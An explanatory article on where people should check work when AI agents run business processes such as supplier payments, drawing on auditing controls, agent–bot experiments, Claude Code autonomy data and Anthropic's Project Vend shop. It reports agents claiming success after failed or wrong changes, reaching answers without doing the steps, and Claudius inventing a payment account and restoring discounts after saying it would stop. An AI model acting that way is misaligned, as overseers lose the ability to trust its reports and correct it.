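# Human checkpoints when AI agents run whole business processes

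## What is a business process, and how is it kept under control?

A business process is a series of linked steps that turns a request into a result, such as a claim into a settlement, a job application into a hire, or an invoice into a payment. Companies usually have a person examine the work at certain points, called checkpoints, where that person can change or stop it. For years companies automated single tasks, often with bots (software that repeats fixed steps in other programs' screens), and people moved the work from one task to the next. AI agents, which choose their own next steps towards a goal and act through software tools, can now run the whole process. The question of where people should still check the work is partly about AI, but much of it is older and comes from accounting, auditing and the study of office work.

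The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) defines a business process as a series of transactions or activities that transforms inputs into outputs to achieve the organisation's objectives. One run through the process, such as one invoice, is a case. A task is a single piece of work within the process, such as typing in the invoice's total. GAO's definition comes from its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the "Green Book", which US federal agencies follow. GAO audits those agencies for Congress and keeps the book in line with the COSO framework that many companies use.

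An exception is a case that the normal rules do not cover, so it is sent elsewhere. For example, a supplier may insist that it delivered goods when nobody can find a record of their arrival. Exceptions matter out of proportion to their number. *Process Mining*, Van der Aalst's overview of methods for reconstructing processes from computer records, gives a typical split in which a fifth of the routes through a process cover four-fifths of its cases. The remaining cases take many different routes and often account for most of the compliance and performance problems.

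A process owner is the named person who answers for a process from end to end and can change it. *Business process owners*, guidance from the benchmarking organisation APQC, recommends one for each core process. The role differs from that of a department head. The head of purchasing answers for orders and the head of accounts payable for invoices, and quite possibly neither answers for whether the right supplier was paid the right amount.

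### Paying a supplier in five steps

Paying a supplier is a convenient example of a business process because nearly every organisation does it and it ends with money leaving the organisation. Traditionally, several departments share the work. Oracle's *How to secure data access to procure to pay transactions* describes one such division for users of its business software, in which procurement maintains supplier records and processes orders, a receiving function takes in the goods, and payables handles invoices and payments. Job titles vary, and a small firm may give all the work to two or three people, but the steps stay much the same. The person doing each step may also notice things that the task does not strictly require them to notice.

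| Step | Who traditionally does it | What that person may notice in passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set up the supplier or change its bank details | Procurement or supplier-records clerk | A local firm of long standing suddenly has an account abroad |
| 2. Read the invoice | Accounts payable clerk | The same bill came last week under a slightly different number |
| 3. Match it to the order and the goods received | Accounts payable clerk, with help from the buyer and the receiving dock | The goods came, but half of them were broken |
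| 4. Code it (choose the account and department that bear the cost) and post it in the ledger | Bookkeeper or accountant | The "repair" looks a lot like a new machine |
| 5. Release the payment | Treasurer or finance manager | This week's total is twice the usual one |

Step 3 can take a lot of labour. Hammer (1990), in *Reengineering Work*, described Ford's North American accounts payable department in the early 1980s, which employed more than 500 people. Before Ford could pay a supplier, the department had to match 14 data items across the purchase order, the receiving record and the invoice. Clerks spent most of their time on mismatches, holding up each payment while they investigated.

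### Controls that somebody designed

Accountants sort controls by timing. A preventive control stops an error before it takes effect, and a detective control finds it afterwards. Matching the invoice in step 3 is preventive, provided that a mismatch blocks the payment. Comparing the ledger with the bank statement after step 5 is detective. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources, and it gave that order extra emphasis in its 2025 revision. The advice suits payments, because finding a mistake does not bring the money back once a transfer has reached a fraudster's account. GAO still wants a mix of both, and warns that the effectiveness of a detective control depends on how quickly the error is corrected.

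Segregation of duties means dividing a transaction so that no single party can both commit and conceal an error or fraud. Deloitte's *Segregation of duties in ERP systems* (enterprise resource planning, the shared software that holds a company's orders, stock and accounts) gives the example of a breach in which an assistant can both amend supplier details and make payments. That assistant controls steps 1 and 5, so they can invent a supplier and pay it. GAO asks managers to separate authority, custody and accounting. In a payments office, that means one person approves the payment, another moves the money and a third records it. GAO concedes that two employees can still get round this division by colluding. Where an office has too few people to divide the work, GAO asks for another control instead.

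The same principle can also work as a detective control. The University of Oxford's *UO Purchase to Pay Audit Report* lists purchases that one person requested, approved and marked as received. A four-stage version lists those where the same person also entered the invoice. The university asks departments to run the report on the first working day after the month ends, and then check whether each purchase was necessary and came from the expected supplier. The obvious weakness is the delay, since a purchase made on the second of the month can go unexamined for about four weeks.

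An approval limit caps what one person may authorise alone. A finance manager might release payments of up to $25,000 in step 5 and need a director's signature for anything larger. Limits spare managers a lot of routine signing, and in 1990 Hammer was already asking what would happen if they reviewed only requisitions above $500, or none at all. But these limits sort cases by size, which is only a rough guide to risk. An $800 invoice with new bank details may well deserve more attention than a $60,000 bill that the same landlord sends every quarter.

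All these controls depend on being able to find out later what happened. An event log is a table of the steps in each case, showing when each step happened and which person or program did it. One row might read "invoice 2041, matched to order, 4 March, 10:32, payables clerk". *IBM Multilevel Process Mining vs de facto Object-Centric Process Mining approaches* (2025) lists three mandatory fields for analysis: a case identifier, an activity and a timestamp. Van der Aalst names the same three and treats the "resource", meaning whoever did the work, as an extra. Controls need it too, because without it nobody can tell from the log whether one person did both step 1 and step 5.

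The order of the rows is also evidence. For example, van der Aalst considers it a sign of a compliance problem when invoices often arrive before anyone has requested the purchase.

The choice of case can also hide errors. Steps 2 to 5 happen once for each invoice, while step 1 belongs to the supplier and may have happened years earlier. Van der Aalst warns that events with no link to the chosen kind of case disappear from the table. So a log with one case per invoice could show four steps done correctly and omit the change of bank details that sent the money to the wrong place.

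An audit trail is a record complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct what happened and who authorised it. For a change of bank details, it would include the supplier's request, the old and new account numbers, the approver's name and ideally a note of the phone call confirming the change. The event log entry for the same change might show only that a clerk changed a field at 9:12.

### Checks that nobody designed

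A well-made fake can get past every control described so far. An employee's doubt is another control, though it appears in no manual. Suppose an email arrives, apparently from a long-standing supplier, with a new account number. The form is complete, the clerk has the authority to enter the change, somebody else will release the payment, and the next invoice matches a genuine order for genuine goods. But the clerk wonders why a firm that has used the same bank for ten years would suddenly move, and calls to check.

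Researchers who watched offices found plenty of activity that the written procedures left out. Suchman (1983) observed staff auditing records in accounts payable, and argued that a procedure does not settle in advance what carrying it out will require, so people work out what it means in each case. *Vignette 1*, a summary of fieldwork by Anderson, Hughes and Sharrock in a catering firm, describes how staff stamped, initialled, signed and coded invoices as the invoices moved round the office, so that a colleague could see almost at a glance where an invoice had been. The staff could also oversee and overhear each other's work. Overhearing can be useful even if nobody planned it, since a clerk who hears a colleague complain about an incomplete delivery will probably check the bill for it more carefully.

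It is hard to say how many errors this sort of noticing stops, partly because it leaves so little evidence. Designed controls leave rejected invoices or missing signatures that can be counted, but a clerk's phone call that prevents a misdirected payment may leave no record. It is also easy to overestimate the clerk, who may be new, tired or on holiday.

Hammer thought that passing work from person to person did more harm than good because it made delays and errors inevitable and blurred accountability. At the insurer Mutual Benefit Life, an application could go through 30 steps, 5 departments and 19 people, and typically took 5 to 25 days. The company then gave each application to a single case manager, and the average fell to between two and five days. This is a serious objection to keeping people between tasks merely because they might notice something. But Hammer's remedy of having one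 person do all the steps conflicts with segregation of duties when the result is a payment. Oxford's monthly report is meant to find employees who perform all five steps.

In its redesign, Ford asked suppliers to stop sending invoices and gave the receiving dock access to a database of orders. The receiving clerk checked each delivery against the database and sent back anything without an order. The computer then matched three items instead of 14 and prepared the cheque. Where Ford installed the new process, head count fell by 75%. Ford had moved most of the old check forward to the dock, where a clerk could refuse a bad delivery before it became a payment problem. It could do this because matching was somebody's official job. If a clerk does a check that the company doesn't know about, the company can't move it and may first learn of it from the errors that appear once the clerk has gone.

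### Where a person can step in

Checkpoints differ in whether the work waits for the person, and in how cases reach that person in the first place.

At an approval gate, the process waits for a person's approval. Oracle's *Review Supplier Bank Details* describes this kind of approval for step 1. The reviewer sees the existing and new details side by side, verifies the new ones against the system of record, and chooses Approve. The approval's value depends on the verification, which needs a source that the fraudster has not reached. If the false number is already in the system of record, it will match the new details.

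In *What is Business Process Automation Anyway?*, Vu, Leopold and van der Aa (2025) examined 18 leading vendors and found that around 80% offered approval support, which lets a manager accept a request, reject it or send it back. An unanswered request delays the process, but only around 30% of vendors offered a way to model escalation, for instance to a higher manager.

An exception queue holds only the cases that a rule has picked out, while the rest go straight through. An invoice for 120 boxes against an order for 100 would go there in step 3. GAO calls this automated approval, suited to lower-risk transactions, with manual review of whatever the system flags. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) adds that a rule-based system may also halt or need human input when no procedure exists for a situation. The queue saves people a great deal of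 time, but the reviewer never sees the cases that go straight through. These would include the fake bank details from the familiar supplier, followed by an invoice that matches in every field, unless somebody had written a rule about new accounts.

In an after-the-fact review, a person checks all or a sample of the work already done. The review does not slow the process down, because no step waits for it. It suits mistakes that a company can reverse, such as a wrong cost code in step 4, far better than those that are hard to reverse, such as a transfer to a stranger. GAO's examples include recovery audits, in which managers review past payments to find and recover overpayments.

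The power to stop the process can cover many cases at once. A treasurer who learns that three suppliers have changed banks in one week might freeze the whole payment run, including dozens of valid invoices, until somebody has made some calls. There may be no request on a screen to approve or reject, so the treasurer has to notice the pattern and have the authority to act on it. Dumas and colleagues describe a similar role for people when agents run a process, in which they may act as supervisors who intervene only to prevent undesired consequences. In supplier payments, the supervisor has to act quickly, because a freeze after step 5 doesn't recover money that has already been sent.

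## How does an agent running a process differ from a bot doing a task?

Bots and agents can both get an invoice wrong, but they make different kinds of mistakes. A checkpoint designed to catch a bot's mistakes can miss many of an agent's.

### Bots follow rules from outside

Work by bots is usually called robotic process automation (RPA). *Robotic Process Automation* (van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl, 2018) defines it as an umbrella term for tools that work other programs through their screens, much as an employee would. The bot opens a window, copies a number from one field, pastes it into another and clicks Save. The paper calls this approach "outside-in" because the programs themselves stay unchanged. The older "inside-out" approach builds or connects the systems themselves, which companies often find too expensive. A bot follows if-then-else rules, which need structured data. In step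 3 of the payment process, for example, a bot might post the invoice if its total equals the order total and otherwise send it to a clerk.

Their example is a university that hires hundreds of people a year. Each new employee's details have to go into separate systems, such as those for salaries, pensions and teaching. Some of these systems aren't connected, so people type the same name and address several times, which a bot can do instead.

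Whether a bot is worth building depends largely on how often the work comes up. Van der Aalst and his co-authors rank types of case from most common to rarest. Conventional automation suits the most common cases, where the volume justifies the cost of building it. Bots suit the cases in the middle, which are repetitive but too infrequent to justify that cost. People handle the rare cases, which take much more time than the frequent ones. In a payments office, conventional software might process the monthly electricity bill, a bot might process invoices from a few dozen regular suppliers, and a clerk might deal with a delivery that arrived half broken.

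When a bot does a task, rare cases go to a person because they are too expensive to automate, whether or not anyone thought a person should see them. An agent can attempt a rare case without a written rule for it, so these cases no longer reach a person just because of the cost of automation.

### Agents choose their own steps

*Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), a research manifesto from universities and companies, describes an agent as running a continuous loop of sensing, reasoning and acting. An agent handling an invoice might look up the order and the delivery record (sensing), notice that some goods are missing and weigh whether to pay in part, wait or ask (reasoning), and then email the supplier (acting). When the supplier replies, the agent reads the reply and the loop starts again. The agent can do this even if nobody planned a step for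 missing goods.

The manifesto distinguishes automation from autonomy. Automation means carrying out predefined work exactly as specified. Autonomy means that the agent chooses how to reach its goals within a frame, which is the set of goals, rules and limits that bound its choices.

Calvanese and colleagues distinguish a normative frame, which sets what is allowed or required, from an operational frame, which prescribes the steps. In their example of late student assignments, a normative rule requires the agent to reject anything submitted after the deadline. An operational frame adds that the agent must look up the student's name, record it in a database and then send an email. The university could replace those three instructions with a single rule that the agent must not delete a rejected assignment without telling the student, and let the agent decide the order of the work. In a payments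 office, a similar prohibition might be "never pay into an account that nobody has confirmed by phone".

A company can build some of these rules into its software instead of relying on the agent to follow them. In one of the manifesto's examples, employees and agents can create and pay purchase orders only through a central system that enforces approval by two people. That seems much safer than putting the rule in the agent's instructions. The agent may misread or never retrieve an instruction, but the system will still block a payment that lacks both approvals.

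Dumas and colleagues separate the question of who carries out each activity from the question of who orchestrates the whole process. Either role can go to a person, a rule-based system or an agent. A detective who leaves the search of criminal records to a bot and the analysis of digital evidence to an agent is still running the investigation. Similarly, a fixed workflow can call an agent to read a document without handing over the process. Dumas and colleagues argue that companies will need systems that support the whole range, from human-driven processes to almost fully autonomous ones. Their position paper doesn't test the idea, but the distinction is useful for deciding where to place checkpoints. An agent that only reads invoices can misread one, but an agent that orchestrates the process can also decide that an invoice doesn't need a person's attention, unless its frame prevents this.

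### One awkward invoice

Suppose a company orders 100 office chairs at $90 each. The supplier delivers 60, then sends an invoice for all 100. The invoice has a new layout and lists a new bank account.

The bot's first problem is the layout. If its rule looks for the total in a box at the lower right and the box is empty, the bot stops and the invoice joins the exception queue. A clerk who opens it has a fair chance of also seeing the missing chairs and the new account. It is worse if the box now holds another number, such as the total before tax, because the bot then enters the wrong amount for this invoice and every later one from that supplier until somebody changes the rule. Van der Aalst and colleagues warned that bots could start making wrong decisions when circumstances change, and that this might go unnoticed for some time. The new bank account may do no harm, because a bot with no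 rule for changing accounts pays the old one.

The agent probably reads the new layout without trouble, then finds that only 60 chairs arrived. It might pay for 60, or it might pay for 100 after finding an email in which the supplier promises the other 40 by Friday. It may notice the new account, find the same number in another recent email that appears to be from the supplier, and take this as confirmation. If a fraudster wrote both, the match doesn't show that the account belongs to the supplier. A busy manager might accept the agent's reason for each step.

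An agent can go wrong like this even when everybody is honest. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026), by Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues at the software company SAP Signavio, describes an agent handling an invoice that doesn't match its order. A standard procedure accepts price differences below €250 for preferred suppliers. A separate policy sends price differences of any size on medical equipment to compliance review. An agent that has found only the first rule would accept a €180 difference on surgical instruments, and could cite the company's own procedure to justify it. Other rules are in software manuals, help articles for particular subsidiaries and the way staff resolved earlier cases. The paper proposes a shared store of such rules, which people would govern and all the company's agents would use.

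These differences affect the exception queue, which works for a bot because the bot stops when its rules run out. An agent finds a way through many of those cases, so the queue gets shorter. This is partly the improvement a manager may take it for, but it also gives clerks fewer chances to notice other problems. With the bot, the chair invoice reached a clerk because of its layout, and the clerk could then have noticed the bank account. The agent can handle the layout itself, so the invoice no longer reaches the clerk.

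Reviewing a sample of finished work can fix fewer of an agent's mistakes than a bot's. Suppose a company pays 1,000 invoices a month, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer examines 60 at random. The chance of finding at least one wrong invoice is about 95% (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), whether a bot or an agent made the mistakes, and the sample will contain three wrong ones on average. If a bot misread one supplier's layout, the reviewer can trace those three to the faulty rule and find the other 47 by searching for that supplier. If an agent made 50 separate misjudgements, correcting the three leaves the other 47 in the ledger. Real agents will often fall between these two cases, because some of their mistakes share a cause, such as a policy they never retrieved.

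A checkpoint designed for an agent can also fail with a bot. A reviewer might judge whether an agent's reasons for each payment make sense, but a bot gives no reasons, and its mistakes can look normal individually. If it assigns the wrong cost code to every repair by one contractor, a person who approves 200 of them one at a time may see nothing wrong. Counting cost codes by supplier would be much more likely to expose the error.

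### Experiments with both on the same work

Two experiments compared a bot and an agent on the same tasks. *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) compared bots built with UiPath, an RPA product, with Anthropic's computer-use agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. The comparison used three exercises from a website for RPA developers, with ten runs planned for each. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared a scripted bot and an agent on a real laboratory portal in Brazil. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small 2025 model. The bot and the agent each collected breast-scan reports for a list of 69 patients, then repeated the whole task a week later.

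| Task | Bot's result | Agent's result | Set-up time, bot and agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a spreadsheet into a form whose fields move (Průcha and colleagues) | 10 of 10 runs, 140 seconds | Froze in its only run | 40 minutes; agent never finished |
| Report when a share price falls below $70 (Průcha and colleagues) | 10 of 10 runs, 54 seconds | 9 of 10 runs, 110 seconds | 38 and 10 minutes |
| Extract data from four invoices (Průcha and colleagues) | 10 of 10 runs, 20 seconds | 6 of 10 runs, 203 seconds | 240 and 15 minutes |
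| Collect the right scan reports (Schulz and colleagues) | 98.9% of decisions correct, 16 seconds per patient | 96.5% of decisions correct, 207 seconds per patient | Not measured |

The bots were faster on every task and at least as accurate, though with only ten runs, even the gap on the invoice task (ten successes for the bot, six for the agent) was not statistically significant. The agent was quicker to set up. Writing its instructions for the invoice task took 15 minutes, while setting up the bot took four hours. However, one developer did all the work and spent about two of those four hours learning the text-recognition tool and fixing a formatting mistake.

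Průcha and colleagues conclude that agents could suit small automations that seldom run, and they redraw the 2018 frequency diagram to include them. A rough calculation supports this. At an assumed $50 an hour, the time saved on the invoice task is worth about $190, enough to pay for about 670 agent runs at $0.28 each. The calculation leaves out the cost of the 40% of runs that failed, which could easily be larger for real invoices.

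The clinic experiment gives a good example of how differently the two kinds of mistake behave. The bot wrongly collected five documents over the two rounds. Schulz and colleagues traced all five to its method of choosing which part of the web page to save, corrected it, and saw no more such errors in later tests. The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, with the same patients and the same instructions. They could not say why. (They also report that both systems collected every expected report for every registered patient, which is hard to reconcile with five misses.)

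Neither experiment shows much about how well the agent copes with change, which is supposed to be its strength. The laboratory's portal kept the same layout throughout. The moving form did test this, and the agent found the right fields each time until the software froze, but the bot also passed. Both experiments also gave the agent little freedom. Průcha and his co-authors switched to step-by-step instructions because the software kept freezing, and Schulz's team left the filtering and downloading to fixed code. The experiments therefore mainly compare two ways of doing a task.

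*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing agents on whole cases and uses much newer models, but it doesn't compare them with a bot. It uses 507 simulated business cases, such as changing a booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to an application. The agent had to question a simulated user, follow company policy and change the right records. A program then checked the final state of the databases, so an agent that failed to issue a refund could not pass just by sending a polite closing message. Each model attempted each case 20 times.

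Claude Opus 5 did best, with 66.5% of attempts correct, and it completed 47.5% of the cases correctly all 20 times. If every case had the same 66.5% chance of success on each attempt, only about 0.03% would come out right 20 times running. So the model could do many cases dependably and usually got others wrong, and a company could find out which are which by repeating trials before it removes a checkpoint. The open-weight model Kimi-K3 was less dependable, with 57.4% of attempts correct and 17.6% of cases correct all 20 times. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) found that reliability depends partly on how people specify the task, so clearer instructions may help.

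Averaged across models, about 80% of the failures involved an agent that did not recover from an error message, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10%, the agent changed a record incorrectly, and in some of these cases it reported success. A bot in the same position would often have stopped. Many of the failed attempts ended normally, so a reviewer who reads only the agent's closing message could easily approve them. But Li and colleagues were able to classify the failures from the recorded tool calls and responses. This suggests that a checkpoint would work better if it sent a case to a person when an action had failed and the agent had gone on without it.

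### Fixed workflows with agents at certain steps

A company could instead keep the fixed workflow and call an AI model only where the work needs judgement, such as reading a badly scanned invoice. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) makes the case for such designs when the stages are stable and known in advance, citing less variation between runs, easier debugging and tighter control of cost. Companies can already buy software that works this way. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes established RPA and workflow platforms that now include blocks for calling agents, for example to draft replies to customers or route incoming messages.

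For reading invoices, a fixed workflow that calls a model only to extract the fields can do at least as well as calling the model directly. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 5,680 invoices, using Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. Fixed text-matching rules correctly extracted 20.3% of the key fields, such as the invoice number, date and total. Direct calls to the model and the fixed workflow both got 80.0%, but the workflow did better on the individual lines of the invoice (80.4% against 74.5%) and typically took less than half the time. Several of the paper's authors work for XY.AI Labs, which makes the system, so an independent test would be useful. Still, the result makes sense, because the hard part is reading the page and the order of the steps hardly changes.

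A fixed workflow still passes on whatever the model misread. At 80% accuracy, one key field in five was wrong, although some of those errors may be harmless formatting differences. Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge that checking the form of an output catches structural errors but cannot detect a believable value that the model made up. In their health insurance example, the program flags a case for human review if a patient's blood-sugar reading falls outside 3 to 20, so a reading of 9.1 that the model recorded as 6.1 passes without review.

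Another design lets the agent do every step but fixes their order. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) gave four open-weight models standard operating procedures from 13 areas of business, in 15,475 trials. In one condition, the model received the whole procedure at the start. In the other, a server released one step at a time, and the model had to report on each before it could see the next. The largest model was Kimi K2.5, a generation older than the Kimi-K3 in the test by Li's team.

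When given the whole procedure at once, the models sometimes reached the right answer without doing the work. Schabert and Peters counted an answer as ungrounded if it was correct but the model had called fewer than half of the expected tools. Across most of the procedures, this happened in only 2.1% to 4.5% of trials, depending on the model. In a procedure for checking business customers, however, ungrounded answers made up 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers. Giving the models one step at a time cut the overall rate to 0.2–0.3%. Ungrounded answers are a serious problem for after-the-fact review because a reviewer who compares answers with the truth would mark them as correct and learn nothing about what the agent will do when a customer looks respectable but isn't.

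Part of the improvement follows from the design, since the model can't reach the end without going through the steps. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool instead of half of them, the two strongest models did slightly worse with single steps than with the whole procedure. The three larger models also lost 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points of accuracy, and the method cost two to three times as much. Accuracy fell most in procedures that branch, where a good choice now depends on what comes later, and it fell by more than 21 points in one procedure for classifying videos. Exceptions in a payments office often branch in this way, so a fixed order may help least with the invoices that need the most care.

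The more a company's work repeats, the further it can take the fixed approach. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month at Microsoft Azure, where Malik works. An agent investigates each new kind of incident freely but waits for a person's approval before it changes anything. After at least ten successful runs, nearly all with the same sequence of actions, the system turns the agent's solution into a workflow with fixed steps and a few model calls. After 50 more successes and a human review of the logic, the workflow can become ordinary code with no AI in it. Eight months after launch, 45% of runs used ordinary code, 30% used the mixed form and 25% still relied on the agent. The cost per incident had fallen by more than 70%. These are one organisation's own figures, without a control group, and network faults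 may well follow more regular patterns than disputes with suppliers.

In the first of these stages, a person approves the agent's changes in individual incidents. By the last, safety depends mainly on a person having reviewed the rule before it went into use. This saves a great deal of time, but a mistake in the review affects every matching case. When an update changed the format of a device's output, the fixed code failed, and the system returned that work to the mixed form until it had a run of clean results. It could do so because the code visibly failed. If the new format had put a different number where the code expected the old one, as in the bot's version of the chair invoice, the code might have kept running with the wrong number.

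## How far do companies let agents run before a person steps in?

In 2025, most agents used in business ran for no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Newer figures come mainly from programming, where people now approve fewer individual actions and let agents work for longer. A few experimental shops have put an agent in charge of the whole business, although people still rescue it fairly often.

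### Ten steps or fewer

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or on trial and surveyed 306 people who build agents. The main survey results cover the 86 systems already in use or on trial. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about steps, 68% reported that their agent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% reported fewer than five.

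An agent can finish a whole business process before reaching a ten-step limit. To pay a supplier, it could read the invoice, find the order, find the delivery record, compare the three, choose a cost code, post the invoice and send the payment in seven steps. An agent repairing software might use all ten just to find the faulty file. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to risk unless one also knows what the steps do.

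Pan and colleagues also write that 74% of the systems depend primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so 74% is the share that used human evaluation at all. Only 31 people answered the question. Of these, 52% used an AI model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Human evaluation also includes experts who check an agent's answers while a team is still developing it, so the figure doesn't show that three-quarters of agents wait for approval before they act.

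In 16 of the 20 teams interviewed, agents followed a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance. Some agents could read company systems but not change them. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in an isolated test environment. Several teams had started with their own employees as users, because mistakes would do less harm and someone could step in more easily.

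Pan and colleagues collected these data more than a year ago, between April and November 2025, when the teams were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Agents have improved a great deal since then. Many participants also came from the researchers' professional networks. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### Programmers approve fewer actions one by one

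Usage logs avoid some of the problems of surveys because they record what people did. The most detailed published logs come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action, such as running a command, but users could switch on automatic approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns to around 9%. (A turn is the work that the agent does between receiving a message and stopping.)

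Anthropic attributes this pattern to experienced users monitoring the agent instead of approving each action. New users who approve every action can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users and may have worked differently from the start. An interruption also doesn't show that the user prevented a mistake. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

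The agent can also stop on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Stopping to ask is useful when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but it would not help with the failures Li and colleagues found in simulated office cases, where agents often carried on as if a failed action had worked.

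The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that each user message led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about 12 actions per message for people who knew the subject well, compared with five for novices.

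By the summer of 2026, asking users to approve each action had become close to a formality. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Users were more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code proposed. A plan is probably easier to judge than a single command, because users can compare it with what they wanted. Some users may also have rejected a plan because they had changed their minds.

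In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. A classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission. Anthropic made the change partly because of an experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

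Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers use it for longer, so independent figures would be useful. Working without approvals is also unusually low-risk in programming, because programmers can test code before anyone relies on it and can usually restore an earlier version. A payments office may not be able to recover a mistaken payment.

Anthropic's first study also looked beyond programming by examining nearly a million tool calls made by agents that other companies had built on its models. A tool call is one action an agent takes through software, such as looking up a record or sending an email. About 73% of the calls appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

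The 0.8% rate may reassure a payments office too much, because an agent that looked up 124 records and then sent $50,000 to the wrong account would have the same rate. The sample also overrepresents long tasks with many small actions, such as editing files, and nearly half of all calls were for software engineering. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls and could not see whether a person later reviewed the result in a customer's own system.

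### Which steps still wait for a person

Some companies have described where people are still involved in particular processes. Pan and colleagues keep their cases anonymous, while Anthropic names several customers that use its automated check.

| Deployment | What the agent does | Where a person steps in |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance approval for patients' treatment (Pan and colleagues) | Looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in a fixed order | Experts review cases in which an AI judge has low confidence, and a random sample of the others |
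| Keeping computer systems running (Pan and colleagues) | Recommends what to do about a fault | Engineers decide whether to carry out the recommendation |
| Adobe's pricing and promotional pages (Anthropic) | Builds and checks pages for more than 90 countries | Engineers review the finished changes |
| Research at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company (Anthropic) | Works overnight to improve scores on internal tests | Staff review the finished changes in the morning |

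The insurance team combines an exception queue with after-the-fact review of a sample, so experts see some of the cases in which the AI judge was confident but wrong. This review works only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong answer. Pan and colleagues note that AI agents in insurance may get feedback only much later, when a company loses money or a patient's approval comes late.

At Adobe and Nuro, the agent does many steps without approval, but a person reviews its work before it goes further. This seems sensible when the agent can finish a draft without affecting anyone outside the company. A payments office could similarly let an agent match invoices and prepare the whole payment run, then have the treasurer release it. The treasurer would need to see more than a total and a list of suppliers, because a changed bank account can look ordinary in a finished payment run.

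Too many approval gates can also leave a company with less control than it intended. The payroll company Gusto adopted the automated check because engineers were tired of permission prompts and had begun to bypass them entirely. Since then, the check has blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions, though some of those actions may have been harmless.

### Shops with an agent in charge

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, gave an agent much more freedom in an office shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which ran for about a month in 2025. The agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose what to stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler.

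The shop lost money. Claudius let customers talk it into discounts, gave some items away and sold others for less than it had paid. Its biggest loss came after a large purchase of metal cubes, which it then sold below cost. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When an employee questioned the discounts, Claudius said it would end them but brought them back within days, so telling the agent about a mistake was evidently not enough to correct it.

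A second account, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers phase two, in which the shop did much better and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It could see what each item had cost, keep customer records and compare suppliers on the web. Anthropic also required it to research prices and delivery dates before quoting them. Prices went up and promised waits became longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic considered this requirement one of the most effective changes. Anthropic withheld access to payments, so Claudius had to check with a person before each purchase.

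Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have started to make money in spite of the chief executive.

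It is hard to say how much each change helped, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period. The employees who were the customers also began to tire of asking for discounts.

People also stopped mistakes that no procedure covered. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Nobody had assigned that employee to check contracts, so the check depended on the right person happening to see the conversation, as with the clerk who wonders about a supplier's new bank account.

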